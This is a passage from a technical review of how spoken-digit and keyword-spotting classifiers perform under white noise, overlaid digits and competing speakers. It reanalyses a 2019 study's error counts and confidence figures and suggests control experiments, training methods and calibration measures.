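| Chernyak and colleagues: words cut from audiobooks, trained without added noise | 94.6 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 56.7 | – | – |
| Wang and Nishizaki: log-mel bands, clean training | 94.7 | 88.8 | 78.3 | – | 48.3 | – |
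| Wang and Nishizaki: MFCCs, clean training | 93.8 | 87.5 | 69.5 | – | 26.9 | – |
| Wang and Nishizaki: raw samples, clean training | 93.7 | 77.1 | 45.9 | – | 12.2 | – |

The first two rows come from the same network design with the same kind of input, but they are 37 points apart at 5 dB. The audiobook words are harder to begin with, because Chernyak and colleagues cut them out of continuous speech, but the gap on clean recordings is only 3.5 points. Most of the remaining gap at 5 dB probably comes from training, because they added the data set's background recordings to 80% of the training examples for the Speech Commands network.

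Chernyak and colleagues write that they did not train on the specific noises in their tests, but Wang and Nishizaki list white noise among the background recordings in Speech Commands. The network in the first row had therefore very likely trained on white noise, even if not on the same samples. A comparison with music supports this. At 5 dB, the audiobook network, which was trained without noise, scored higher with music than with white noise (74.0 against 56.7), while the Speech Commands network scored higher with white noise (93.5 against 90.5). The flat curve in the first row shows how well a network can cope with a noise it has trained on, so it is a poor guide to how a digit classifier trained on clean speech will behave.

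Wang and Nishizaki's three networks are a better comparison for that. The researchers tuned each network's depth separately for its type of input, so the input isn't the only difference, but the gaps are large. At 0 dB, the network with log-mel bands got nearly twice as many words right as the one with MFCCs, although both inputs start from mel bands. This may be partly because MFCCs spread each disturbed band over all the coefficients.

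They also tested pink noise, whose power falls with frequency much as speech's does. At 0 dB the MFCC network scored 64.4% in pink noise and 26.9% in white noise. Both noises had the same total power, but the white noise had more of it in the high bands, where speech is weak. It is therefore hard to judge a test's difficulty from the SNR without knowing the type of noise.

In *AdaKWS*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2025) used random noise with fixed strengths of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 instead of fixed SNRs. At these strengths, a small network trained on Speech Commands reached 71.0%, 53.5% and 41.3% accuracy. These results can't be placed on a curve of accuracy against SNR, because the SNR depends on the loudness of each recording.

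The network's normalisation layers subtract an average and divide by a spread, both stored during training. Xiao and colleagues next recalculated these two statistics from batches of noisy test recordings, without using the correct answers or changing anything else in the network. Accuracy rose to 84.0%, 75.1% and 67.4%. So a good part of the loss came from the noise shifting the values inside the network, and the evidence for the right word was still there. Testers can also recalculate these statistics by accident, because many programs do it automatically if the network is left in training mode. The noise curve then looks better than it would for a device that receives one command at a time.

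### The 2019 result

Redden and colleagues made one noisy copy of each of their 5,000 test recordings. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 75.04%, or about 1,090 more errors. The network's mean confidence fell from 78.5% to 50.8%. Most of the wrong answers were seven, eight or nine.

They consider 75% "suitable performance for many applications" and call it impressive given how heavily they had altered the files. That assessment is generous for anything longer than one digit. If errors are independent, a classifier with 75% accuracy gets all four digits of a PIN right 32% of the time, compared with 88% for one with 96.8% accuracy.

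The result is hard to judge without the SNR, which they don't report. The curves in the table reach 75% at about 19 dB for the network with raw samples, 15 dB for the one trained on audiobook words, 13 dB for the one with MFCCs and 9 dB for the one with log-mel bands. The network trained with noise would reach it below −5 dB. The 2019 network used MFCCs and clean training, so 13 dB is the closest match. But ten digits are easier to tell apart than the 35 words used for the table, so the noise in the 2019 test may well have been louder than that.

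Redden and colleagues write that most of the files were difficult to understand and that some might be unintelligible to listeners, but they report no listening test, so both statements are impressions. These impressions don't settle how strong the noise was relative to the speech. If the researchers added noise of one strength to recordings of different loudness, the 75% accuracy could be an average over two very different groups of recordings. A classifier that kept its 96.8% accuracy on three quarters of the recordings and guessed on the rest would score 75.1%.

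In the study, this network lost about 22 points at an unknown level of white noise, so we can't tell whether it is unusually fragile or sturdy. Testing a rebuilt network at nine known levels would show how sturdy that network is and whether a modest 20 dB already does harm.

### Training with noise

The usual remedy is to add noise to the training recordings while keeping the correct labels. Baranger and Maison tested it on an unusually large scale. They trained 40 networks under each condition on the 35 words of Speech Commands. The networks covered five basic designs and had between 20,000 and 37 million weights. Instead of white noise, they used two groups of recorded noise, one of vehicles and motors and the other of explosions and gunshots. The SNR varied at random between −5 and 25 dB in training and was 5 dB in all the noisy tests.

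The table shows the error rates of the best networks, in percent. The first two columns of results are for networks that receive mel spectrograms. The last column is for networks that receive the output of HuBERT, a large model that other researchers had trained on a great deal of speech.

| Test recordings | Clean training | Noise training | Noise training, HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, clean | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
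| With the noise recordings used in training | 13.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| With other recordings of the same kinds of noise | 15.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| With noise from MUSAN, a separate public collection | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Digits from a Texas Instruments collection, clean | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice, clean | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Among the spectrogram networks, noise training removed more than half of the errors in every noisy test. But it nearly doubled the error rate on words from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The error rate barely changed on the Texas Instruments digits, but those were already easy. A tester who used only Speech Commands would have missed the harm, because accuracy on its clean recordings improved. HuBERT avoided this loss of accuracy, but it needs an amount of computation that Baranger and Maison call huge, so it is an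 awkward choice for a small device.

The choice of test noise matters just as much. MUSAN was the easiest of the three noises for the best clean-trained network and the hardest for the best noise-trained one. Baranger and Maison add the change in accuracy on clean speech to the change on noisy speech. By this measure, averaged over all 40 networks, training on both groups of noise gained 16 points when the test used the same noise recordings, 15 points with new recordings of the same kinds of noise, such as engines and gunshots, and only 1 point with the other sounds in MUSAN.

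They also calculate a robustness score from the gap between a network's accuracy on clean Speech Commands recordings and its accuracy on another test set, but this score is harder to interpret than the error rates. For networks trained with vehicle noise and tested on Common Voice, the score is 30.41, by far the highest in the study, even though accuracy on that test fell. The score is an average of ratios, so one network with a gap close to zero can dominate it. A network can also reduce its gap by getting worse on clean speech.

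Clean accuracy was at best a rough guide to accuracy under noise, explaining 71% of the variation among clean-trained networks. Network size predicted little, but input features made a large difference. Mel spectrograms did far better than raw samples and also better than MFCCs, the same order that Wang and Nishizaki found in white noise. So nobody could have predicted from the 2019 network's 96.8% accuracy on clean digits how it would do in noise, and its MFCCs may have put it at a disadvantage.

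Training with noise helps a network most when that noise resembles the noise in which it will be used. *Normalise or condition?* gives full curves for one design trained in three ways and tested with rotor noise from a drone not used in training.

| Training | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 98.0 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 15.8 |
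| Noise supplied with Speech Commands | 96.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 71.6 | 53.3 | 29.9 |
| Rotor noise from another drone | 96.7 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 42.8 |

The clean-trained network lost 12 points at 20 dB, a surprisingly large drop for such mild noise. Some of the drop may come from the test's "silence" class. The network classified every clip of pure rotor noise as a word, and these clips make up about a twelfth of the test set. If the accuracy figures include them, they account for about 8 of the 12 points. A ten-digit classifier has no silence class, so it wouldn't lose points this way.

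Noise adds to the power of each band, so a seemingly easier remedy is to subtract an estimate of it. In the drone study, this helped only when combined with noise training. One version raised average accuracy over the noisy levels from 81.2% to 83.2% for the network trained on rotor noise, but lowered it from 54.0% to 40.2% for the clean-trained network. Subtraction also changes how the speech appears in the bands, so a network has to train on the result.

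The benefit of noise training also varies between designs. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) found that training with background noise, echo and speed changes cut one transcription system's word errors on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5%, but another's only from 19.9% to 18.9%. They measured its effect on deliberately designed attacks separately.

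A tester can hold back some noise recordings, or preferably a whole collection, for the test, but can't do the same with white noise. Two draws of white noise differ in every sample but have the same average spectrum, so a network trained on white noise has in effect already been trained on the test noise. Testing whether its robustness carries over requires a different kind of sound. *Behavior of Keyword Spotting Networks Under Noisy Conditions* (2021) includes such an experiment, with white and pink noise in the training recordings and traffic, conversation and running water in the test.

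## Running the overlaid-digit test

For the overlay test, Redden and colleagues picked one recording of each digit from the test speakers' files, choosing those the network had classified with confidence closest to 100%. They laid each of the other nine digits over each base digit at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the overlaid file's amplitude. Ten base digits, nine overlaid digits and five levels make 450 mixtures.

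The network got 118 of these 450 wrong, an accuracy of 73.8%. The paper also gives the accuracy as 73.4%, which is probably an error because no whole number of correct answers out of 450 produces that figure. The network had classified all ten base recordings correctly when they were clean, so accuracy fell by 26 points, though the abstract gives the loss as "around 20%".

The result is hardly comparable to the 75% under white noise, although the two figures are similar. The noise figure covers 5,000 recordings at a single unknown level, while the overlay figure averages five levels and uses only ten recordings. Picking the ten easiest recordings could also have shifted the result either way. Typical base digits would probably have produced more errors, because easy ones are hard to disturb. But the same ten files apparently also served as the overlays, and a very clear "seven" may cause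 more errors than a mumbled one.

### Errors at each level

Redden and colleagues don't report accuracy at each level. They write that most overlays could cause an error only at 50%, but only 90 mixtures were at that level, so at least 28 of the 118 errors occurred at lower ones. If louder overlays never caused fewer errors than quieter ones, at least 24 errors occurred at 50%, so accuracy there was at most 73% and could have been far lower.

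Many of the errors at low levels came from one recording, the "six", which the network misclassified in about 33 of its 45 mixtures (73%). An overlaid "seven" caused an error at the 10% level, but an "eight" did so only at 50%. The "three" accounted for another 17 errors, so two of the ten base recordings produced about 50 of the 118 errors. Without the "six", accuracy would have been 79%, and a different recording of "six" might well have changed the overall result by several points.

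Unequal loudness could explain this pattern if the "six" was quiet and the "seven" loud. "Seven" may also be effective because of how it sounds. Both words begin with [s], so a faint "seven" only has to alter the rest of the word. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

### Two digits and one permitted answer

White noise mostly hides evidence for the right digit, whereas an overlaid digit also adds evidence for another. During the near silence of the [k] in "six", even a "seven" that is 20 dB weaker overall can supply nearly all the sound. The network then receives parts of both words, and some of those parts match patterns it learned from recordings of "seven".

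Counting only the base digit as correct can also make the task impossible. Suppose the 2019 test had included an overlay at 100% amplitude. "Seven" laid over "six" and "six" laid over "seven" would be identical audio, but the correct answer would be "six" for one file and "seven" for the other. No classifier could get more than half of such mixtures right. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, describe recognising words against a single competing talker as "ill-defined" without a cue. In their experiments, they first gave people and neural networks two seconds of the voice to follow.

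A classifier with a softmax output also cannot report both digits. In *Spot keywords from very noisy and mixed speech*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that raising one softmax score lowers the others. They replaced softmax with a separate score between 0 and 1 for each word, so that "six" and "seven" can both score close to 1. On clean recordings, the two kinds of output were about equally accurate.

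It is fair to count the overlaid digit as an error if the task is to name the louder digit and the base digit is louder. The base digit is louder in a 10% overlay of equally loud files, but in a 50% overlay the two digits have equal power if the overlaid file has twice the amplitude of the base file. A tester who uses this rule should measure the SNR of every mixture and stop a few decibels above 0. Below 0 dB the overlaid digit is louder, so a classifier that names it is correct.

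An application can also specify whose words count. *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords* is about devices that should respond to only one person, so accepting the right word in the wrong voice is an error. *Personalized Keyword Spotting for User-Defined Keywords Leveraging Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that, with false alarms held to 1%, a system that ignored the voice missed 97% of the genuine keywords in one test, while a system that also checked the speaker missed 29%. But the classifier needs some way to identify the right speaker, and the 2019 network had none.

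Cornell, Balestri and Sénéchal (2021), in *Implicit Acoustic Echo Cancellation for Keyword Spotting and Device-Directed Speech Detection*, discuss a smart speaker that picks up a keyword in the audio it is playing. They argue that a model cannot ignore this keyword if its only input is the mixed audio, because the keyword is valid. They therefore give the model a copy of the playback as a second input.

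If the network outputs a digit that is in neither recording, the answer is wrong under any rule. This seems to have happened at least eight times in 2019. Of the roughly 33 errors on the "six", 13 (39%) were "seven", but only five of the mixtures with that base digit contained a "seven". A tester should separately count answers that match the base digit, the overlaid digit and neither digit. Recording how often the two highest scores belong to the two digits in the mixture also helps, because it shows whether the network detected both even though it can output only one.

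### Separating the second digit from the added energy

Any added sound can cause errors if it is loud enough. To find out how much of the drop in accuracy depends on the overlaid sound being a digit, the tester replaces it with other sounds at the same SNR and keeps the same base recordings. Each replacement shares only some of the overlaid digit's properties.

The simplest option is speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the average spectrum of speech. To make it from a "seven", the tester trims the silence, takes the Fourier transform of the whole word, keeps the strength of each frequency, randomises the phases and transforms the result back. The noise has the same power at each frequency as the "seven" but doesn't sound like a word. White noise is a poor substitute because it has much more of its power in the high frequencies than speech does.

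An overlaid word differs from steady noise in loudness as well as content. It has quiet moments, when a recogniser can pick up parts of the base digit. In *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures*, Castro Martinez, Spille and colleagues (2022) used eight added sounds ranging from steady speech-shaped noise to a single talker, with intermediate steps such as noise that rises and falls eight times a second and noise that follows the loudness of real speech. For a digit test, the tester can create an intermediate step by multiplying the speech-shaped noise by the changing loudness of the "seven".

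The same set includes noise-vocoded speech, which replaces the fine detail of a voice with noise but preserves how loudness changes in each frequency band. It is a doubtful control for a classifier that uses MFCCs, because the network may still classify a vocoded "seven" as a "seven".

A small experiment suggests that the comparison with noise can come out differently at different levels. Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, mixed an English narrative with a competing male speaker, with a version of that speaker scrambled between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, and with speech-shaped noise. He then measured how uncertain a neural speech recogniser was about each 20-millisecond slice, using the entropy of its scores,

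H = −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i),

where p_i is the score for symbol i. H is zero when one symbol gets the whole score, and reaches about 5 bits when all 31 symbols tie. At 20 dB, the entropy was about 0.16 with the intelligible speaker and 0.11 with noise, and the scrambled speaker gave about the same result as noise. At 0 dB the order of the two speech versions reversed, with 0.67 for the intelligible speaker and 0.85 for the scrambled one. Bleeck's explanation is that the scrambling filled in the quiet moments.

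Bleeck treats entropy as a stand-in for human listening effort, but the experiment measured only the recogniser's uncertainty, on one narrative with one competing speaker. The gap at 20 dB is small and may not hold for other recordings. Still, if the ten files were equally loud, the 2019 overlays ranged from 20 down to 6 dB, so a control run at only one of those levels could be misleading.

Reversing the overlaid digit preserves its power, average spectrum and pauses, but puts its sounds in the wrong order. Experiments with human listeners often use reversed speech for this purpose. Thomas, Galvin and Fu (2021), in *Interactions among talker sex, masker number, and masker intelligibility in speech-on-speech recognition*, found that whether the competing talkers had the same sex as the target talker affected recognition when the competing speech ran forwards, but not when it ran backwards.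 Some digits still sound fairly similar when reversed. "Six" played backwards still starts and ends with [s], so the tester should look at the results for each digit.

Another control is to overlay one speaker's "six" on another speaker's "six". The mixture has a second voice and extra energy, but both speakers say the same digit. The 2019 design did not include these pairs because it used only the nine other digits as overlays.

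The tester can also delay the overlaid digit. *Dynamic Slimmable Networks for Efficient Speech Separation* (2025) measures overlap by dividing the time during which both people are speaking by the length of the shorter utterance, not counting silence at its ends. If "six" runs from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds and "seven" from 0.35 to 0.95 seconds, they overlap for 0.25 seconds and the ratio is 50%. At 0%, one digit follows the other, so neither is obscured. The tester should try both orders, because the network might favour whichever digit comes first or last.

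The table shows how to interpret each control when it is compared with the ordinary overlay at the same SNR.

| Control | About as many errors as the ordinary overlay | Clearly fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-shaped noise | Power and average spectrum are enough to explain the drop | The digit's timing or content adds to the harm |
| Noise that follows the digit's loudness | The network need not be responding to a second word | The changing spectrum of the digit matters |
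| Reversed digit | Speech-like sound is enough, in any order | The order of the sounds matters, as it would if the network detects the second digit |
| Same digit, another speaker | The second voice or poor alignment does the damage | The conflict between two digits does the damage |
| Digits in succession, no overlap | The network is choosing between two intact digits | The overlap itself matters |

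If the controls cause more errors than the overlaid digit, the quiet moments in the overlaid digit are probably helping the network. If the network says "seven" as often with reversed or noise versions of "seven" as with the real word, those answers don't depend on the word being recognisable.

Ten recordings are too few for this test. There are 90 ordered pairs of different digits, so using 50 pairs of recordings for each gives 4,500 mixtures per level, compared with 90 in the 2019 study. The base and overlaid recordings should usually come from different speakers, with the combinations of men and women balanced. In AudioMNIST, where most speakers are men, two speakers drawn at random are the same sex about two-thirds of the time. Competing speech interferes most with human listeners when it resembles the target voice, according to the review in *Effect of relative masker levels on speech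 recognition in two-talker maskers*. A network may behave differently, particularly if its MFCCs discard most pitch information.

The experiment by Griffith and colleagues is a good model for this design. They combined 976 recordings with nine kinds of added sound at five SNRs between −9 and 3 dB, and tested the clean recordings too. The added sounds included English talkers of the same and the opposite sex, a Mandarin talker, babble, music and steady noise. Both the people and the networks did better with noise than with competing speech, and better with Mandarin than with English. The researchers separately counted answers that came from the competing talker's sentence, which were uncommon but became more frequent at lower SNRs and when both talkers had the same sex. The networks had a sample of the target voice, so a digit classifier without one would probably name the competing word more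 often.

### Recognising commands when someone else is talking

Systems that transcribe whole sentences can also fail badly when a second person speaks. In *Simultaneous Speech Recognition and Speaker Diarization for Monaural Dialogue Recordings* (2019), a recogniser trained on clean speech had a word error rate of 7.9% with one speaker and 88.0% with two. A recogniser that also received a sample of the target speaker's voice had an error rate of about 21% on the same mixtures. The target speech was therefore still recoverable, though some of this improvement may have come from training on mixtures. The second recogniser's error rate was about 26% on the test set that contained only men and about 18% on the two sets with both sexes.

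Household devices rarely have a voice sample for everyone who might use them, so *Wake-Cue-ASR* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the wake word instead. The system transcribes only the command that follows the wake word in the same voice. If the wake word is missing, or somebody else speaks the command, the system should output a special "reject" answer. On a difficult set of smart-home recordings, it got 16.15% of the characters in the commands wrong and rejected 91.56% of the commands from other speakers. It therefore failed to reject about one in twelve of those commands, in ordinary household conditions where nobody was trying to deceive it.

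Training a system to ignore an overlaid voice can teach it to ignore similar voices too. Cornell and colleagues trained a detector for speech addressed to an Alexa device, using simulated playback in a synthetic male voice. Afterwards it missed more real requests, even when nothing was playing. Cornell and colleagues attribute this to the detector apparently having learned to treat male voices as playback, since most of the test speakers were men. A digit classifier could similarly learn to ignore women's voices if, for example, the overlaid voice in its training mixtures was usually a woman's.

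Large audio models can take the cue as a written instruction. Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, mixed two stories of about three minutes each at roughly equal power, one read by a man and one by a woman. They told the models which speaker to focus on and asked questions about both stories. For stories in English, GPT-4o Audio answered 85.8% of the questions correctly for the speaker it was told to follow and 84.8% for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% and 82.3%. Human listeners, for whom English was a second language, scored 72.5% and 60.4%, a wider gap than either model's.

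The paper interprets the small gap as a lack of selective attention. But the models had to answer questions about both speakers, so their answers about the second story aren't mistakes. A model could understand both speakers and still follow instructions from only one. For a digit test, the finding mainly shows that these models retained the second speaker's words, which is useful or harmful depending on what the models do with them.

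### Training on mixed recordings

The most common way to train on mixtures is mixup, which blends both the recordings and their labels:

x′ = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x_j,
y′ = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j.

Here x_i and x_j are two recordings, y_i and y_j are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a mixture of "six" and "seven" gets the label "0.7 six and 0.3 seven". Shi and colleagues object that this label marks neither word as definitely present, although a listener may clearly hear both. Their alternative, mix training, gives both words a label of 1 whatever their relative loudness, as long as neither is extremely quiet.

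They compared these methods on Speech Commands. They also tried ordinary augmentation, which mixes a command with other speech that contains none of the keywords and keeps the command's label. The table gives percent accuracy for the simplest of their three networks, a convolutional network.

| Training | Clean recordings | Both words in a mixture of two | Quieter word, at a tenth of the other's amplitude | Command under speech at ten times its amplitude |
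|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings only | 96.0 | 52.9 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| Augmentation with other speech | 96.3 | 64.5 | 16.2 | 38.7 |
| Mixup | 96.7 | 81.5 | 38.8 | 24.1 |
| Mix training | 96.8 | 85.8 | 56.5 | 28.2 |

For the mixtures in the second results column, an answer counts as correct only if the two words in the mixture have the two highest scores. To test whether the network could find the quieter word, the researchers set the louder word's score to zero and checked which word then scored highest. The clean-trained network rarely found the quieter word. This makes the effect of a 10% "seven" in the 2019 study more surprising, and adds to the suspicion that the file was loud or the "six" was quiet. After mix training, the network found the quieter word more than half the time, so the recording contained usable evidence of it.

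Mix training didn't reduce accuracy on clean speech, but it may not help in the 2019 test. It trains a network to report both digits, whereas that test counts only the base digit as correct. A network that gives "six" a score of 0.97 and "seven" a score of 0.98 has identified both digits correctly but would still be marked wrong. Mixup labels are more suitable for a device that has to name the louder digit, because they give the louder word the larger share. Shi and colleagues don't report how often each network ranked the louder word first, so we can't tell from their results how much either method would have raised the 73.8%.

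In *MT-HuBERT*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) moved the mixing to an earlier stage. They trained a large speech model on unlabelled mixtures of two voices, teaching it to identify the sounds of both, and then trained a small classifier on top with only 15 examples of each command. On mixtures of two equally strong commands, it got both right 71.5% of the time when those examples were clean and 79.8% with mix training. A similar model trained only on clean speech scored 55.8% and 65.4%, respectively. With three commands at once, which never occurred in its training, the new model's accuracy fell to 65.9%.

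A classifier that handles overlaid words well may still fail under other changes to the audio. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues trained classifiers on data sets including Speech Commands, using mixup and several other kinds of augmentation. They searched for filters that made each mel band slightly louder or quieter throughout a recording. Even small adjustments sharply reduced accuracy, and on Speech Commands the search found more harmful filters than random trials within the same limits. Training on the harmful filters restored much of the accuracy, but took up to ten times as long on the larger data sets.

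## Reading the errors: confidence, favoured wrong answers and sample size

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. If a device receives a wrong digit with a confidence of 0.3, it can ask the speaker to repeat the word, but it will probably act on a wrong digit with a confidence of 0.95. It also matters whether the wrong answers are spread over all ten digits or are nearly all "seven". Redden and colleagues published enough about their network's errors to examine both points, though some of their conclusions don't hold up in a fairer comparison.

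### How confident the network was when it was wrong

| | Clean | White noise | Overlaid digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5,000 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 75.04% | 73.8% |
| Mean confidence, all answers | 78.5% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| Mean confidence, correct answers | 79.5% | not reported | 79.4% |
| Mean confidence, wrong answers | 46.6% | not reported | 57.5% |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 75% | 3 | not reported | 20 |

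Redden and colleagues give the last row as a share of all recordings, 0.06% for clean speech and 4.4% for overlays. This 74-fold increase combines two changes. Errors overall were about eight times as common in the overlay test, and each error was about nine times as likely to have a confidence above 75% (20 out of 118, or 17%, compared with 3 out of about 160, or 2%, for clean speech). Some of the 20 had confidences in the upper 90s.

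A device that ignored every answer with confidence below 75% would have caught all but three of the errors on clean speech but let through one in six of the errors on overlays. It would also have ignored some correct answers. The paper doesn't give the number, but it was probably large, because the average confidence of correct answers on clean speech was only 79.5%.

The correct answers have almost the same mean confidence in both tests, 79.5% and 79.4%. Redden and colleagues conclude that the network was about as confident with a second digit in the recording as without one. But the clean figure comes from about 4,840 ordinary recordings, and the overlay figure from ten recordings they had picked because the network was almost 100% confident in them. For those ten, the overlays lowered the mean confidence of correct answers by about 20 points and that of all answers by about 26. White noise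 lowered mean confidence by 28 points on its 5,000 recordings. The two kinds of added sound therefore lowered confidence by roughly the same amount, and confidence was higher with overlays than with white noise mainly because it started higher.

The selection also makes the wrong answers harder to compare, because the errors on clean speech came from recordings that were already difficult, while those on overlays came from ten of the clearest recordings in the test set. The rise from 46.6% to 57.5% may be due to the second digit, which adds real evidence for another answer, or it may be specific to these ten files. A tester could find out by adding overlaid digits and speech-shaped noise to the same base recordings at the same SNR and comparing the confidence of the errors.

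### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that reports 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*). The 2019 network was underconfident on clean speech, where its accuracy was 18 points above its mean confidence, and more so under noise, where the gap was 24 points. If the network scored each recording in segments a tenth of a second long and averaged the results, a few ambiguous segments would lower its confidence.

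In the overlay test the two averages are almost identical, 73.6% and 73.8%, which suggests near-perfect calibration, but the network was too confident when it answered "nine". It gave that answer wrongly 41 times, with a mean confidence of 68%. Only 45 mixtures had "nine" as the base digit, so at most 45 of its "nine" answers were right, and "nine" was correct at most 52% of the time. For the averages to agree, the network must have been too cautious in other answers.

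To stop such errors cancelling out, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the averages within each group. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N answers and has accuracy acc_b and mean confidence conf_b. Huo and colleagues use ten groups: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The absolute value prevents cancelling between groups but also hides the direction of the error, so they separately count wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7.

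One study tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, on 400 sentences mixed with noise at 29 signal-to-noise ratios from 10 down to −18 dB. The noise had the spectrum and changing loudness of speech but contained no words. Word errors began to rise steeply below 0 dB, but Whisper's confidence fell accordingly until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB, where its calibration worsened. At −5 dB and below, 11.1% of the tokens (words or parts of words) it produced were wrong with high confidence, compared with 5.0% between 5 and 10 dB.

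The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier example, a raw score of 6 for "six" and 0 for the other digits gave a confidence of 0.98. With T = 1.5, the score becomes 4 and the confidence 0.86. The answer stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. Huo and colleagues trained a small extra network to flag tokens that looked overconfident and choose a temperature for each. In heavy noise, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confidently wrong tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. It hardly improved the separation of right from wrong tokens. When the confidence threshold was set to misclassify equal shares of right and wrong tokens, that share fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

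Temperature scaling could easily worsen a digit classifier's calibration on overlaid speech if the tester chose T on clean recordings. The 2019 network was underconfident on clean speech, so the best T there would be below 1, which would raise the confidence of every prediction. On the overlays, mean confidence would then exceed accuracy, and more than 20 errors would probably have confidence above 75%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse on shifted data even where accuracy partly held up, and work by Guillory and colleagues in which confidence-based estimates of accuracy became less reliable. A tester should therefore choose T on mixtures like those in the test, made from other speakers' voices.

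Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, point out that a system can be perfectly calibrated without looking at its input. A digit classifier that gave every digit a score of 0.1 for every recording would be right a tenth of the time, exactly as its confidence implied. They recommend cross-entropy instead, divided by the value that such a system would get. For ten equally common digits this is

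C = −(1/N) · Σ ln(p_correct) / ln(10),

where p_correct is the score of the correct digit. A recording adds 0.07 to the sum if the correct digit has a score of 0.86, 1 if it has 0.1, and 1.7 if it has 0.02. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and an average above 1 means that the scores are worse than no information at all.

### Do the errors follow the overlaid digit?

The network wrongly answered "seven" and "nine" 41 times each, which makes up 82 of its 118 errors. Each digit was overlaid in 45 mixtures. Redden and colleagues infer from the errors that "seven" and "nine" are especially effective digits to overlay. However, the 82 errors are grouped by the network's answer rather than by the overlaid digit, so the inference works only if the network tends to name the overlaid digit.

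Some of the published numbers can be used to check this. The network classified the recording of "three" as "seven" or "nine" in 16 of its 45 mixtures. Only ten of the 45 contained an overlaid "seven" or "nine" (five levels for each digit), so in at least six cases the network output a digit that was not spoken in the mixture.

The recording of "six" adds the eight or more cases already mentioned, in which the classifier answered "seven" although the mixture contained no "seven". That count assumes the paper's 39% is a share of the 33 errors on "six". The wording could also mean 39% of the 45 mixtures, but no whole number out of 45 gives 39%. Together, the two recordings account for at least 14 wrong answers that match neither digit in the mixture. The total for all ten recordings may be much higher, since the paper gives no such breakdown for the other eight.

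For most digits, the overlays also rarely made the network answer with the overlaid digit. In 360 of the 450 mixtures, the overlaid digit was not "seven" or "nine". The network gave only 36 wrong answers other than "seven" and "nine", so it could have named the overlaid digit in at most 36 of those 360 mixtures. An attacker overlaying one of these other digits would therefore have succeeded at most 10% of the time on average, even though the five overlay levels went up to half the amplitude of the overlaid file. For "seven" and "nine", judging by the counts alone, the success rate could have been anything up to 68 out of 90.

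Redden and colleagues write that users could fairly consistently make the network mistake "six" for "seven". That may be true, but most of the roughly 13 cases didn't involve an overlaid "seven", and many other digits apparently had the same effect on this recording. A table with one row for each pair of base digit and overlaid digit, giving the network's answer at each of the five levels, would have shown which overlaid digits produced this error. It would have 90 rows and fit in an appendix.

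### Why seven and nine?

The recordings of "seven" and "nine" may have been louder than the others. This could explain many of the errors in mixtures that contained one of them, but it can't explain the 14 or more errors in which the digit was absent.

Redden and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means that a network has learned peculiarities of its training recordings that don't carry over to new ones. The usual sign is much lower accuracy on new data than on training data. The network got 96.8% on ten speakers who weren't in its training set, so it can't have overfitted badly in this sense. It may still have learned cues that work for any clean recording but fail when the file contains other sound. A tester can retrain the network several times with different random starting weights to see how far the favoured digits depend on accidents of training. If one copy favours "seven" and "nine"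 and the next favours "two" and "four", the preference has little to do with how the digits sound.

Acoustic similarity explains some pairs better than others. The [s] that "six" and "seven" share may explain why a disturbed "six" was classified as "seven", but "three" has no obvious resemblance to "seven" or "nine". If similarity were the main cause, the same confusions should also dominate the 160 or so errors on clean speech, but Redden and colleagues write that the preference for "seven" and "nine" appeared only with the altered recordings.

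A third possibility is that the network defaults to certain digits whenever the input is too degraded to recognise. The main evidence is the white-noise test, in which most wrong answers were "seven", "eight" or "nine" although the noise contained no digits. The network usually assigned these answers only slightly higher confidence than the alternatives.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a general tendency that would produce such near-ties. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of each of the ten digits, that guess is a probability of 0.1 for each digit. Their examples include pictures of cars with increasing noise and handwritten sixes rotated by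 increasing angles.

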